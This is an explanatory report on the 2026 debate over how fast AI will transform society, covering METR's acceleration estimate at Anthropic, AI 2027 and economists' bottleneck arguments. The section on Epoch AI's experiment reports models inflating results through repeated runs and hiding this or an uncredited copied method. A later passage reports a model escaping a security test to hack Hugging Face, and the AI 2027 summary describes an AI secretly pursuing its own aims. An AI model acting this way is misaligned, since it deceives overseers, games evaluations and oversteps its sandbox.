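# Why people doubt rapid AI change: how advocates and sceptics argue, and how technical communities respond

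## What is claimed, and who disputes it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is improving quickly, and the people who follow it most closely disagree about what will result. Some expect it to remake science, the economy and politics within a few years. Many others doubt this, including engineers who use AI every day and find it useful. In this report, an *advocate* argues that AI will probably transform society within years, and a *sceptic* doubts the speed or the scale of the predicted change. Advocates do not necessarily welcome the change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one leading advocate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, as "scared, sad, and angry" about his own prediction.

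### Three claims in one

Advocates usually make three claims together. The capability claim is that AI systems' capabilities, meaning what they can do when tested, are improving fast. The self-improvement claim is that AI will soon speed up its own development. The transformation claim is that society will change profoundly soon afterwards.

The claims about AI capability, faster AI research and social change each need their own evidence. Test scores are good evidence for the capability claim but weak evidence for the other two. Whether AI speeds up AI research depends partly on whether a model that writes good code can also choose good experiments. Whether society changes depends on hospitals, courts, employers and voters, whose behaviour the tests don't measure.

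Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out the advocates' position as a chain of three claims: AI will automate most of the work of building better AI; this feedback loop will soon produce systems far beyond the most capable humans; and those systems will change the world at an unprecedented pace, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it reaches widely used products; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement to people forecasting different stages. For example, a researcher who predicts human-level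 AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

It is quite possible to accept the capability claim and reject the transformation claim. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, do exactly that. They expect capabilities to go on improving quickly, and they take self-improvement seriously enough to have started an organisation that will, among other things, measure it. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace for society. Their example is medicine. Suppose AI finds promising drugs much faster than chemists do. Each drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks, and a faster search at the front of the queue leaves the trials as long as they were. (Kapoor and colleagues would like to shorten the trials too,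 and complain that people who spot the bottleneck tend to stop there.)

Advocates reply that a sufficiently capable AI would get round such obstacles or remove them. Sarma and colleagues allow for a version of this, since very capable systems might help with their own deployment and so avoid the long delays of earlier technologies. The disagreement here is about how well human institutions would keep slowing deployment, and a better test of AI would not settle it.

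### The vocabulary

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and the date depends heavily on which level is meant. As Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), "Different people are talking about different things." Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later, in 2116. Forecasters have moved much closer since then, but a timeline is still nearly useless unless it defines the level it forecasts.

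A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, tasks overlap, goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the job was done well. The best-known measure in the dispute is the *time horizon*, from METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Lee reports METR's estimates that GPT-4 managed tasks of about four minutes in 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026. The second figure is very uncertain, with METR's range running from 5 to 66 hours.

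*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into ordinary work, along with the new habits, organisations and laws that this requires. It can lag well behind the technology. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after firms first adopted it. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Both facts come up constantly in this argument, usually on opposite sides, but they measure different things. The ChatGPT figure counts people who opened an account, which takes a minute, while the factory figure measures the time until productivity rose, which required rebuilding factories around electric motors.

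*Recursive self-improvement* means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. People use the phrase for two different situations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, which covers plenty of work already under way. Sarma and colleagues reserve it for systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. A company leader who says self-improvement has begun and a sceptic who says it is nowhere in sight could therefore be describing the same laboratory. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, avoid some of this ambiguity by defining a milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. Roughly, a company has reached it when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team with no AI.

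*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some writers set a higher bar, such as AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Both definitions require breadth, so a system that beat every mathematician at proofs but could not plan a business would not qualify.

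### The position in December 2026

Several AI capabilities are no longer seriously disputed. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and mathematicians have verified the proof by computer. This year, as Williams recounts, AI systems also found thousands of previously unknown security holes in widely used software. Mother Jones describes the leading models as superhuman at mathematics and at parts of theoretical physics. AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps without a person directing each one, write working software and often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day. The evidence for the self-improvement claim is unsettled. METR concluded in November that AI progress at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. OpenAI used a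 similar measure and found that its own progress had sped up only slightly. It is too early to judge most of what advocates of the transformation claim predict.

### Who is arguing

The most vocal advocates are the leaders of AI companies, some of whom now also want to slow AI development. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He also says that AI's growing ability to build its successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that companies must therefore slow down. Das (2026), in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told Das that people who think they can control the speed are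 deluding themselves.

Independent forecasters and safety researchers often make stronger claims than the companies do. Lifland and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of runaway progress. In November 2026 they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless progress was deliberately slowed. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Mowshowitz, who shares most of their worries, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting. Not all of these forecasters and researchers are fully independent. Paul Christiano, who was among the most alarmed that autumn, sits on OpenAI's board, and METR takes no money from the laboratories but needs their permission to look inside them.

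Advocates who agree that AI will change rapidly still disagree about the consequences. Amadori and colleagues sort expert views by the outcome each expects. Some experts think that whoever first builds superintelligence will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Others expect humanity to lose control of it, probably leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Amodei takes the dangers seriously but still wants the technology built, and he hopes it will advance medicine.

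Academic critics come from several disciplines and are not a unified group. The best known are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Economists tend to accept the claims about AI's capabilities but forecast small effects on growth. According to the Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, yet expects it to contribute only modestly to growth in the medium term. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that large gains have to wait until AI can do the vast majority of the steps that now hold production back. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Tyler Cowen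 guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, and says this estimate does not come from pessimism about the models. Compounded over thirty years, that would make an economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, a large gain but far less than advocates expect. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to this question of bottlenecks.

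Henry Farrell, a political scientist, is unhappy with both sides. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, he compares AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also process vast amounts of information and changed how people live. In his view, the debate about speed draws attention away from how AI affects social relations, a question that computer scientists are the wrong people to answer.

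Working programmers have the most direct experience of anyone outside the laboratories. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". But programmers disagree about what the tools can do. OpenAI's internal figures suggest one reason is that success varies by task, so two engineers at the same company could honestly give opposite reports. Its agents succeeded on their own at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

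Mathematicians joined the argument in large numbers only in 2026, when AI began to settle problems they cared about. Their position is unusual because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language, such as Lean. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, responded to the results by repeating a capitalised expletive four times (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). Other researchers have accused OpenAI of overstating how new its results were and failing to credit earlier work.

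### What sceptics are sceptical of

Some sceptics hold that the tools do not work, or at least do not do what their makers say. In *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*, the Turkish version of an essay for MIT Technology Review, Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender treat the year's announced breakthroughs largely as marketing. Bender is known for the phrase "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that produces likely sequences of words without understanding them. In a 2026 interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA*, she calls the prophecies of doom and of utopia the same story, since customers hear from both that an all-powerful machine is about to arrive.

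Gebru and Bender make a good point that mathematics and programming feature so heavily in the announcements because answers in both fields are easy to verify, which makes it easier to tune a system on them. Kapoor and colleagues, who think the tools work, see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones; when they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. But whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether the machine understood it. The general claim that AI "doesn't work" did not hold up in 2026, though the argument is still a reasonable warning against assuming that success in mathematics will carry over to management or nursing.

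Other sceptics, including Jones, Cowen, and Kapoor and colleagues, grant that the tools work but still expect change to come slowly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), calls current capabilities impressive but argues that the famous benchmarks badly overstate what AI manages in real work. Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), finds that people are taking up AI in an ordinary, almost boring way. Williams, who has much sympathy with this group, calls its scepticism "responsible" because its members acknowledge how fast capabilities have grown, though he thinks they concede more than they tend to notice. None of their arguments is conclusive, and the best ones dispute the speed and scale of the change but not its direction.

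Some critics object to the change itself. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for educators, attacks the idea that technology moves along one track called progress and that everyone else must adapt. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped automation in post-war America. On this view, even calling AI "normal technology" is a way of telling people they have no choice. Watters also denies that AI works as advertised, but the objection about power does not depend on that. Even if every product worked perfectly, it would still be fair to ask who decided that schools should use it. Kapoor and colleagues answer that defending existing arrangements for their own sake can do harm, and give as an example the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

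Wanting to stop AI therefore doesn't reliably show which side someone is on. Lifland and colleagues also want an industry-wide pause, because they expect the technology to work.

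## The advocates' case for rapid change

Most advocates who expect upheaval within years base their forecast on recursive self-improvement. AI systems have improved along a fairly steady trend, and they can increasingly do AI research. Once AI does much of that research, each generation of systems helps produce the next one sooner, and the gains compound.

### How the feedback loop works

The trend is the best documented part of the argument. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported in February that AI's abilities were doubling about every seven months on METR's measure of software tasks, and that the latest results were ahead of that trend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate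 by the time of the essay. This revenue also feeds the loop by paying for more computing power to train and run the next models.

AI research is a good candidate for automation because nearly all of it happens on computers. Researchers write code to test an idea, train a model, study the results and try again. Anthropic keeps an index of how much of this work its model Claude does. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude "led" 26 percent of the measured work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human oversees it. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area. Anthropic produces these figures itself, and the industry has no standard method for comparing companies.

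Speeding up one task does not speed up a whole project by the same amount. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if coding takes half of a researcher's time, and AI can't speed up or replace the other half, even instant coding would only double the researcher's output. (Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with this way of modelling it.) The loop therefore needs AI to help with most of the research process, including choosing what to try.

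To illustrate the compounding step, suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, the next 6, the one after that 3, and so on. The sum 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … approaches 24 but never exceeds it, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into 24 months. Hardly anyone expects this literally, but it shows why advocates think progress could go from brisk to overwhelming with little warning.

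The example assumes that every generation halves the development time, without end. That is a strong assumption, because later improvements tend to be harder to find. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, AI has to make research four times as fast with every generation to halve the development time. If it makes research only twice as fast, each generation still takes 12 months. Some steps may also have a minimum length, since training a large model takes time however capable its designers are. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

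| Time per generation, starting at 12 months | Generations finished by month 24 | Generations finished by month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 12 months | 2 | 5 |
| Falls by a fifth each time | 2 | Unlimited |
| Halves, but never below 3 months | 4 | 16 |
| Halves every time | Unlimited | Unlimited |

For the first two years, a loop that eventually runs away looks almost the same as no loop at all. A bottleneck does not necessarily prove the sceptic right either. If each generation takes at least three months, there is no runaway, but a new generation still arrives every quarter. All of this also assumes that each generation is as big an improvement as the last. If the improvements keep shrinking, even a long series of them might not amount to much.

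Economists have built more careful versions of this argument. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, cites models in which automated research achieves in months what would take many years at the current rate of progress.

### *AI 2027*: the argument as a story

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, presents the feedback loop as a story with dates. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that sets out to build AI that is good at AI research. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress, meaning the discovery of better methods, 50 percent faster than it would be without AI. By early 2027, Agent-2 has raised the pace to three times normal. Agent-3, which codes better than any human, arrives in March and raises it to about four times normal. Agent-4 follows in September and raises it to about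 fifty times normal, or roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week.

By then Agent-4 is secretly pursuing aims of its own. The evidence leaks, and a small committee has to decide whether to continue, with a Chinese rival close behind. The story has two endings. If OpenBrain races ahead, its AI eventually wipes out humanity. If it slows down and rebuilds its systems more safely, humans survive, but a handful of people hold enormous power. Even in this scenario, a shortage of chips limits progress. Agent-4 runs as hundreds of thousands of copies that think much faster than people, but the speed-up stops at fiftyfold because the company can't test all their ideas.

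The authors explained why they wrote a scenario. The heads of the leading companies were predicting superhuman AI within about five years, yet hardly anyone had described a plausible path to it. Writing out the whole path brings up questions that a general forecast leaves hidden, which is also why armed forces play out wars that may never happen. And concrete predictions let other people state where they disagree and check later who was right. (The authors have since moved their own dates more than once.)

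Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true as a whole. Ten independent steps with a 90 percent chance each have only about a 35 percent chance of all happening. It is therefore fairer to judge *AI 2027* by its central claim, that AI will speed up AI research by a growing multiple, than by whether a whistleblower appeared in the right month. In 2025 nobody outside the AI companies could measure that multiple.

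### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first serious attempt by outsiders to assess AI R&D acceleration using a company's internal data. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work.

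The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The result depends quite heavily on the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understate how good its models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

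The advocates' case also depends heavily on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no lasting change in the trend. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain. They also account for the rise from 1.7, Anthropic's own recent estimate, to 1.9.

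METR weighed this alongside evidence that it could not publish. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Members of the team disagreed about these judgements.

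The finding is also limited to "well-specified" tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to messier work. METR also gave reasons its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. It found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it said it was not confident in this finding.

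The report's most dramatic figure, which is also its weakest, comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff estimated that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR had already criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and leading framing, and noted that people are bad at judging this sort of thing about themselves.

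Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said so at the top of the report, and added that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

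According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and found that the report understated the acceleration. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so a sceptic might suspect it of exaggerating its progress, but METR's finding counts against that suspicion.

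### From twice the pace to superintelligence

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that a doubling matters much more than it sounds, because AI must be speeding up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The reasoning starts from a doubling in the rate of AI progress and works backwards to how much faster methods must improve. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose methods and compute each used to contribute half a unit of progress a year. To double the total, methods must contribute one and a half units a year, three times as much as before. If methods used to contribute two-thirds of the total, they must contribute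 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which no amount of hiring could achieve.

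Cotra notes that tenfold is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls. The match adds only a little support, because METR had already called the polls very weak evidence and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour mattered only half as much as experiment compute, the same method would give a range of 8 to 27, even before the allowance for harder ideas.

The last step in the argument is that these gains compound. If better models keep speeding up researchers, who then build better models sooner, what Cotra calls a "naive" extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project said that METR's figures, if correct, meant AI was accelerating research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

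Cotra's formula can also support a more cautious reading, in which a tenfold gain in labour only doubled the pace of progress and the next doubling would take much more labour. To reach four times the old pace with compute growing as before, Anthropic would need to find better methods 5.5 to 7 times as fast as it once did. That would take about 30 to 50 times the original labour, again before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Advocates find this plausible because a company can copy AI workers, run them faster and replace them with better ones. They may be right, but the one-year figure depends on a second doubling, and the first is not evidence that a second is coming.

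Cotra also judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The policy sets that threshold at roughly a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed so far.

### Hidden evidence and the cost of compute

Reactions to METR's report ranged from physical nausea to indifference. Dean Ball of OpenAI collected some of them in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The doubters included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. Critics complained that the redactions left the report without enough empirical rigour, and that Anthropic's progress seemed to come from spending on compute, which was growing even faster.

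METR largely concedes the point about redactions. For readers who trust only the published evidence, the index supports anything from almost no acceleration to an almost threefold one, most likely about double. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends far more on unpublished evidence.

METR is confident that growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the faster trend. That compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the change only if its own growth had also sped up. Ball replies that companies also need compute to run their models, known as inference compute. Anthropic uses it to run models that write software, design experiments and produce training data. Every leading laboratory has expanded its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period.

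Ball is right about the spending, but it gives little reason to doubt that AI is speeding up research. AI agents use inference compute when they work on experiments, so crediting the compute is largely the same as crediting the AI. The spending is a stronger objection to the forecast, because a loop that runs on purchased compute can go only as fast as its owners can raise money and find hardware. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August, all using chips that had to be paid for.

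Ball calls the broad sense of recursive self-improvement weak recursion and the narrow sense strong recursion. Weak recursion is common in the history of technology, as when railways carried the rails for new railways. Strong recursion, in which a technology plans and builds its own successor, has never happened. Ball reads the METR report as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion, since people presumably specified the "well-specified" tasks. METR's interviews support this reading. Staff said that AI mostly helped them and did not yet make important contributions alone, though METR saw signs that this would change soon. So Ball and Cotra mostly agree about what is happening inside Anthropic now, but they differ on how alarming it is and how soon AI might go from helping with the work to taking it over.

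### Can AI do the research alone?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested something close to strong recursion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which AI agents had to invent a training method without human help, from the first idea to the final analysis. The researchers picked a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They chose two leading models that had never seen the paper describing it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access and instructions to beat a strong existing method.

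Neither method came close to the human one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared the methods after similar running times, the figure fell to 15 percent, and Sol appeared to have achieved this by copying techniques it already had access to. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A human therefore had to check everything, which used up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

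The newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, but they had probably been trained on the human paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without disclosing that it had done so. Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several failures. Neither matched the original result. The models therefore lacked good ideas and also struggled to implement one they already knew, even though implementation is supposed to be their strength.

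Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. Their result is compatible with METR's, because METR studied thousands of people and machines working together, while Epoch AI studied machines alone on a single problem with a modest budget. A company could double its pace with assistants that would fail Epoch AI's test. But the test does undercut any suggestion that the loop can already run without people. OpenAI's own target for an AI researcher that can advance the field is March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

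### How advocates present the case

Many people meet this argument as a chart, and few as a chain of premises. Coast FM described the whole technology world as seeming to hang on the latest update to METR's graph, and each new point can set off a round of excitement or dread. Such charts often use a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line that is easy to extend with a ruler. The same data can also support two interpretations. Todd notes that AI revenue looks like a fairly straight line over the whole period, which suggests steady growth, while the yearly figures show it speeding up. Whether it keeps speeding up depends on Anthropic maintaining its tenfold annual growth as it becomes most of the total, and extending a line can't settle that.

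Others hear the argument from people who work at AI companies. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that their companies were close to automating AI research and were moving faster than they could handle. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 1*, describes the letter as partly a response to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a security test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, later signed the letter.

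Insiders see unreleased models months before anyone else, so it would be a mistake to ignore them. Mowshowitz is exasperated that so many people, including METR's own team, were surprised by the November assessment when the companies had been saying much the same for months. But insiders' forecasts go well beyond what they have seen. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel laureates across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to clarify what that prediction meant and casts doubt on it.

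Advocates usually finish by asking people to act before they are certain. If the loop is real, conclusive evidence may come only when it is too late to intervene. Mowshowitz argues that any plan that needs AI to stay manageable beyond 2027 is bad, even though superintelligence that year is far from certain. He also argues against plans that fail if superintelligence comes later. Christiano wants a pause until security and the methods for controlling AI are much better.

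This is the reasoning behind insurance, and it is sound up to a point. People insure houses that will probably never burn down, but they also consider the premium, and the prospect of catastrophe does not by itself justify every precaution. Ball lists what a ban on using AI to improve AI would sacrifice, including new medicines, new materials and much of the work on AI safety, which itself relies on AI. He would still require the largest companies to take in outside evaluators, disclose dangerous incidents and submit to safety audits, which would sacrifice fairly little if the advocates turned out to be wrong.

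## The case for gradual change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that an AI model changes very little until people use it. They therefore think advocates are mistaken to argue mostly about how fast AI could improve inside a laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did. They call this the median outcome but assign it no probability. The word "normal" is also partly a recommendation, since they think people can and should keep control of AI without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

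Mounk objected to the title in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, saying that anything on the scale of electricity sounds rather abnormal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also reject the label of sceptic, and point out that they expect larger effects on jobs than most economists who study the question.

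### Four stages, each with its own delays

Narayanan and Kapoor see four stages between a new kind of model and a changed society. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations, laws and customs adapt. The table is based on slides Narayanan used to present their Knight First Amendment Institute essay at a World Bank conference.

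| Stage | Example | Usual measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much it helps users | Making it reliable |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

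Unreliability is the main obstacle to turning a model into a product. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a food delivery app that can deliver meals but works only 80 percent of the time, so nobody would depend on it.

Safety concerns slow adoption further in high-stakes work. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it appeared to predict were ones doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will fare or behave, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

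Ordinary office work has fewer safeguards, but people still change their habits slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures predate capable coding agents and are a poor guide to use today, but they show that a tool can be widely used without people relying on it much.

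Slow deployment can also hold back invention. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving, which produces better data. But progress took more than two decades, because developers had to show that a few cars were safe before they could put many on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn by trying things out on people, as in drug testing or economic policy.

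These arguments make a good case that new models take a long time to change society, which few people deny. (Narayanan and Kapoor say many readers find their thesis almost tautological.) The case that this will take decades is weaker. Electricity needed new wiring and new factory buildings, whereas a company can give its whole staff a better model overnight, and the model can help teach them how to use it.

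### Why a new model should not change the forecast

Many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing when it came out in 2025, and interest in the essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was strange, because they had never predicted that AI capabilities would stall. They expect slow effects because of what has to happen after a model is released, and a weak model doesn't change those steps. By the same reasoning, an impressive model shouldn't count against their view, since even one that proved the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't change how a hospital buys software.

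They even regard GPT-5 as a success of sorts. Hardly anyone had been using the slower "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, and GPT-5 switched to them automatically. They think product improvements like this now matter more than further gains in capability.

The argument is mostly right, but it goes a little too far. Narayanan and Kapoor count poor reliability among the things that slow adoption, and a better model can be more reliable. If a new system made so few mistakes that nobody needed to check its work, companies could adopt it much faster, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have good reason to forecast faster change. They partly allow for this, since they planned to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular kinds of work, though they think such capabilities would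 not always be enough to do so.

They also acknowledge that the parts of their view depend on one another, so if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". That is a reason to prepare for both possibilities, since a plan for some average of the two might suit neither.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a job takes ten days, and AI can speed up seven of them but not the other three. However fast the AI becomes, the job will always take at least three days, so it can never go more than about 3.3 times as fast. Programmers know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

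overall speed-up = 1 / (b + (1 − b) / s)

Here *b* is the share of the work that AI can't speed up, and *s* is how much faster it makes the rest. With *b* at 30 percent, a tenfold speed-up of the rest makes the whole job 2.7 times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up makes it 3.26 times as fast, and an infinite one 3.33 times. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold speed-up, so AI capability could keep rising steeply while the job hardly gets any faster.

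A 3.3-fold increase in output per worker, spread over 30 years, would still mean growth of about 4.1 percent a year. Smith (2026), in *Something feels weird about this economy*, notes that American productivity grew by about 2.8 percent a year in its best decades since the Second World War. Productivity could therefore grow at a historically high rate even with a permanent bottleneck of this size.

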